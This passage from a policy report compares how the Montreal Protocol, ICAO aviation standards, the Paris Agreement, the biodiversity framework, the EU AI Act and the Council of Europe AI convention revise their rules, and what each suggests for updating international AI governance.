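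Measurements also reveal problems. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) notes that a 2022 assessment found that emissions of some controlled chemicals were larger than scientists had expected. At their meeting in November 2026, the parties discussed a persistent gap between the emissions of the gas HFC-23 that countries report and those that scientists observe. They encouraged countries to share data voluntarily but could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations.

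An AI version of the Protocol could list thresholds for testing models and let governments tighten them by adjustment. It would need an amendment only to cover a new kind of risk. Reviews every four years would be far too rare, since at METR's latest rate AI time horizons would grow about ten-thousandfold in that time. The UN AI panel already reports every year, so governments could review the thresholds yearly.

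It would be harder to check whether countries complied with rules on AI. Scientists can compare a country's report on a gas with measurements of the air, but they have no similar independent way to measure the models a company is developing.

The Protocol also gave developing countries ten extra years to meet many of its limits, and a fund pays their agreed extra costs of complying. In November 2026 the parties settled on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, including $360 million in new money. Without a comparable offer on AI, poorer countries would have less reason to accept limits that other governments could tighten later.

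### Aviation: follow the standard or declare a difference

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets common rules for air travel, manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices, most of them in 19 annexes to the Chicago Convention of 1944. A revision starts with a proposal for a new or better standard and usually takes about two years to reach adoption, though ICAO can move faster on urgent matters.

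ICAO's 36-state Council adopts the amendment. According to an EU document on the Dutch site Parlementaire Monitor, the amendment then takes effect within three months, or a longer period that the Council sets, unless a majority of all ICAO member states disapprove. *ICAO Amendment Process*, an undated reference article, says a majority had never disapproved.

A state that cannot or will not follow a standard must tell ICAO immediately how its own rules differ, according to a document on EU Monitor. A standard binds a state only if the state has not declared a difference, so a government that does nothing has accepted the new standard. ICAO calls this "conditional binding force" in a letter to governments.

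ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 44 to Annex 15* (2025) shows the timetable for a change to the rules on flight information. ICAO wrote to governments on 17 April 2025, giving them until 4 August to disapprove and until 27 October to declare differences.

This system keeps thousands of technical rules up to date, but governments carry them out unevenly. ICAO's *USOAP Report 2022–2024* found that audited states had put into effect an average of 68.67 per cent of the required safety oversight measures, and only 56.05 per cent of those on investigating accidents. These scores measure governments' oversight, not the share of flights that are safe.

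Declaring differences has weaknesses too. A paper for ICAO's 2013 Assembly found the guidance on what counts as a difference unclear. ICAO also explains that states must declare to it only their differences from standards, not from the separate procedures for air navigation, although they must publish significant differences from those too. Speed is another problem. A later Assembly paper, ICAO (2022), notes that the public, industry and governments expect quick action on new technology, while some of the resulting standards are complex to implement.

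Declared differences could improve on the words "as appropriate" in the OECD's provision on stopping AI systems. A government that did not require a tested way to shut down AI agents would have to say so publicly, and other governments and customers could act on that information. In aviation, governments can respond strongly, because a country need not recognise another's aircraft and pilot safety certificates if they fall below ICAO's minimum standards. Keeping out an AI model that people can reach over the internet is much harder.

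### The Paris Agreement: a new pledge every five years

Under the 2015 Paris climate agreement, each government sets its own target and submits a new one every five years. Each new target is supposed to go further than the last. Other countries don't vote on these targets, and no government has to ratify the agreement again. Two years before new targets are due, governments review their collective progress, as they first did in 2023.

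A fixed date saves governments from arguing about whether a revision is necessary, but they may still miss it. About 95 per cent of the parties to the Paris Agreement missed the February 2025 deadline for their latest pledges, although most had submitted one by the climate conference that November.

The pledges have probably helped. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that fully meeting them would limit warming this century to between 2.3 and 2.5 degrees, down from the 3 to 3.5 degrees it projected when governments adopted the agreement. Cheaper solar and wind power has also helped, and the pledges still fall short of the agreement's aim of keeping warming well below 2 degrees. The United States left the agreement for the second time in January 2026.

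AI companies already make something like Paris pledges. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers agreed to publish their own safety frameworks. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being* (2025), a report by a group of mostly Chinese experts, lists the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which link precautions to what a model can do. But the companies have no common date for revising their frameworks, and no agreement forbids a company from weakening its own.

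Governments could ask for both, with each new version at least as strict as the last. This would be hard to judge for AI. Climate pledges can be compared in tonnes of carbon dioxide, but a company might replace one AI test with another that is stricter in some ways and looser in others.

### Biodiversity: late, but with a plan for measurement

Governments replaced the Aichi targets on nature much as they had replaced the MDGs. The targets' 2020 deadline prompted the revision, and the parties to the UN's biodiversity convention began planning a successor in 2018. They meant to adopt it in Kunming, China, in October 2020, but the pandemic delayed them, and they adopted it in Montreal in December 2022.

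The Kunming-Montreal framework has 23 targets for 2030. It is a decision under a binding convention, so governments did not have to ratify it. The conference is supposed to decide by consensus, but the Chinese minister chairing it declared the framework adopted shortly after the Democratic Republic of the Congo's delegate said the country could not support it.

The old targets expired two years before the new ones existed, so countries had eight years to reach the new targets instead of the planned ten. An expiry date for AI principles could leave a similar gap.

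The parties did better on measurement because they adopted a monitoring plan at the same meeting as the targets, whereas the SDG indicators came long after the goals. Some of the main indicators had no agreed method at that point, and the parties settled the remaining details only in February 2025. Even so, negotiators had to discuss how to measure a target while they could still change its wording, an option the SDG statisticians never had.

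Countries were slower to act. The parties had asked one another to submit revised national plans by their next conference, in October 2024, but only 44 of 196 had done so by the time it ended.

### Binding rules on AI

#### The EU's power to amend its lists

The EU's AI Act took three years to pass, from 2021 to 2024. Lawmakers expected parts of it to become outdated quickly, so they allowed the European Commission, the EU's executive, to change those parts by "delegated act", a measure that the Commission adopts itself. The Commission can add uses of AI to the law's high-risk list if they fall within areas the law already names, such as employment and education, and are at least as risky as the uses already listed.

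The Commission can also change the threshold above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, originally set at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations during training. If the computing power used to train the largest models grew fourfold a year, a threshold that covered only the largest model today would, after two years, cover models trained with a sixteenth of the computing power used for the largest model at that time.

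Before adopting a delegated act, the Commission consults experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. If neither objects, the change applies throughout the EU without any national vote.

Like the ozone treaty's procedure, this one is quick for subjects the law already covers and slow for new ones. The Commission must consider every year whether the high-risk list and the list of banned practices need changing, but changing the banned practices requires new legislation, which the Commission can only propose.

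The EU made its largest change to the Act so far without using this power. The duties for high-risk AI were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards that companies would need were not ready. Tanner and colleagues report that the EU postponed these duties by 16 months, while the Act's transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned.

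Postponing the duties took ordinary legislation, which the EU passed in less than a year. EU lawmakers can evidently move fast, at least on a delay that the companies concerned have little reason to resist. Until the duties apply, no one faces new requirements when the Commission adds a use to the high-risk list. Being able to update the list quickly therefore did little to help with the slowest part, which was writing the standards.

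#### A treaty that every party must agree to change

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The World Internet Conference's report calls it the first legally binding international treaty on AI. Countries outside Europe can join, and the United States was among the first to sign.

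The convention is harder to revise than any of the four agreements above. A party, the organisation's Committee of Ministers or the conference of the parties can propose an amendment. The Committee of Ministers then has to approve it, and it takes effect only after every party has accepted it. One reluctant government or slow parliament could therefore block a change indefinitely.

This matters less than it would in a treaty full of thresholds, because the convention mostly contains broad principles. The conference of the parties can also discuss how to interpret them and make recommendations. But the convention took its definition of an AI system from the OECD's 2023 revision, and every party would have to agree before the treaty could adopt any later OECD change to it.

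### Which models do researchers favour?

Most proposals for AI start from an institution and give less detail on how its rules would change. Chesterman (2026), a law professor at the National University of Singapore, names three popular candidates in *Architecture Without an Architect*, a review of Matthijs Maas's book on global AI governance: the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites; CERN, the European physics laboratory; and the IPCC. The World Internet Conference's experts also draw on the IPCC and the atomic energy agency, along with the World Health Organization and, for settling disputes, the World Trade Organization. They value the IPCC partly because its repeated assessments let rules develop along with the science.

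Some proposals come closer to the procedures compared here. In 2023 Robert Trager, a political scientist at Oxford, and his colleagues proposed an international AI organisation modelled partly on ICAO. It would certify countries whose regulation met its standards, and members would refuse imports from countries that failed, giving AI standards the kind of border check that aviation has.

A 2024 paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposed a broad convention with separate protocols, the structure governments used to protect the ozone layer. Camelli and de Mooij recommend a similar structure, a framework with annexes.

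Maas does not pick one model, because he thinks several overlapping institutions let governments experiment and learn from each other. He would regulate what AI systems can do rather than ban particular techniques, because such bans rarely match the harms people want to prevent. Chesterman thinks this is too optimistic. He asks who would build any of these institutions, since governments control markets and the supply of chips while a few companies decide what to develop and when to release it.

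None of the four procedures resolves his question, though the ozone treaty comes closest. It also dealt with few producers, which governments regulated by limiting national production.

### The missing treaty

The strongest procedures depend on a binding treaty, and AI has no global one. Governments accepted future adjustments when they joined the Montreal Protocol, and a duty to declare differences when they joined the Chicago Convention. Chesterman describes the international response to AI as "overwhelmingly non-binding". He recalls that governments at the UN's 2024 Summit of the Future had no appetite for ambitious new institutions and lacked the money for them. He thinks major changes of this kind usually follow a crisis, but cites the Montreal Protocol as a case where swift action was possible.

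The countries that matter most would also be the hardest to bring into a treaty. Under the Protocol's voting rule, the United States and China could both vote against a limit and still be bound by it unless they withdrew, and neither is likely to accept that for AI.

But soft law avoids the problem of ratification. The OECD adopted its new definition of an AI system 23 days after its committee approved it, whereas the ozone adjustments of 1995 took eight months to become binding. The OECD's text lacks an early enough review date and a rule that makes an update take effect unless governments object. Governments could add both without a treaty. For instance, the OECD Council could let its committee revise a technical annex each year unless a majority of members disapproved. It could also ask any government that departed from the annex to declare the difference.

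Such an annex would suit definitions, testing methods and guidance on AI agents, where governments mostly need to know what others are doing. It would not suit strict safety limits, because a government could ignore it without penalty. Binding rules do not guarantee compliance either, as the aviation audits show.

### The procedures compared

The last two rows cover the process that produced the SDGs and the OECD's review of its AI Recommendation.

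| Procedure | What triggers a revision | Who decides | Must states consent again? | Time taken | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol adjustments | Expert assessment at least every four years | All parties, by consensus or a double majority | No | About eight months from agreement to effect in 1995–96 | 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances phased out |
| Aviation annexes | A proposal for a new or better standard | ICAO's Council, unless most states disapprove | No, but a state can declare a difference | About two years to adoption | Rules stay current; audited states average 69% implementation |
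| Paris Agreement pledges | A fixed date every five years | Each government, for itself | No, each writes its own pledge | Five-year cycle, with many pledges late | Lower projected warming, still above the agreed aim |
| Kunming-Montreal framework | Expiry of the Aichi targets in 2020 | All parties, by consensus | Political agreement, no ratification | About four years, finishing two years late | Monitoring plan adopted with the targets; most national plans late |
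| SDG process | Expiry of the MDGs in 2015 | All 193 UN member states | Political agreement, no ratification | 39 months from Rio to adoption | Adopted on time; 15% of measurable targets on track in 2026 |
| OECD review | A report within five years of a revision, or the committee's own initiative | The OECD Council, on its committee's proposal | Political agreement, no ratification | 23 days from committee approval to adoption in 2023 | Two revisions by 2024; no mention of AI agents |
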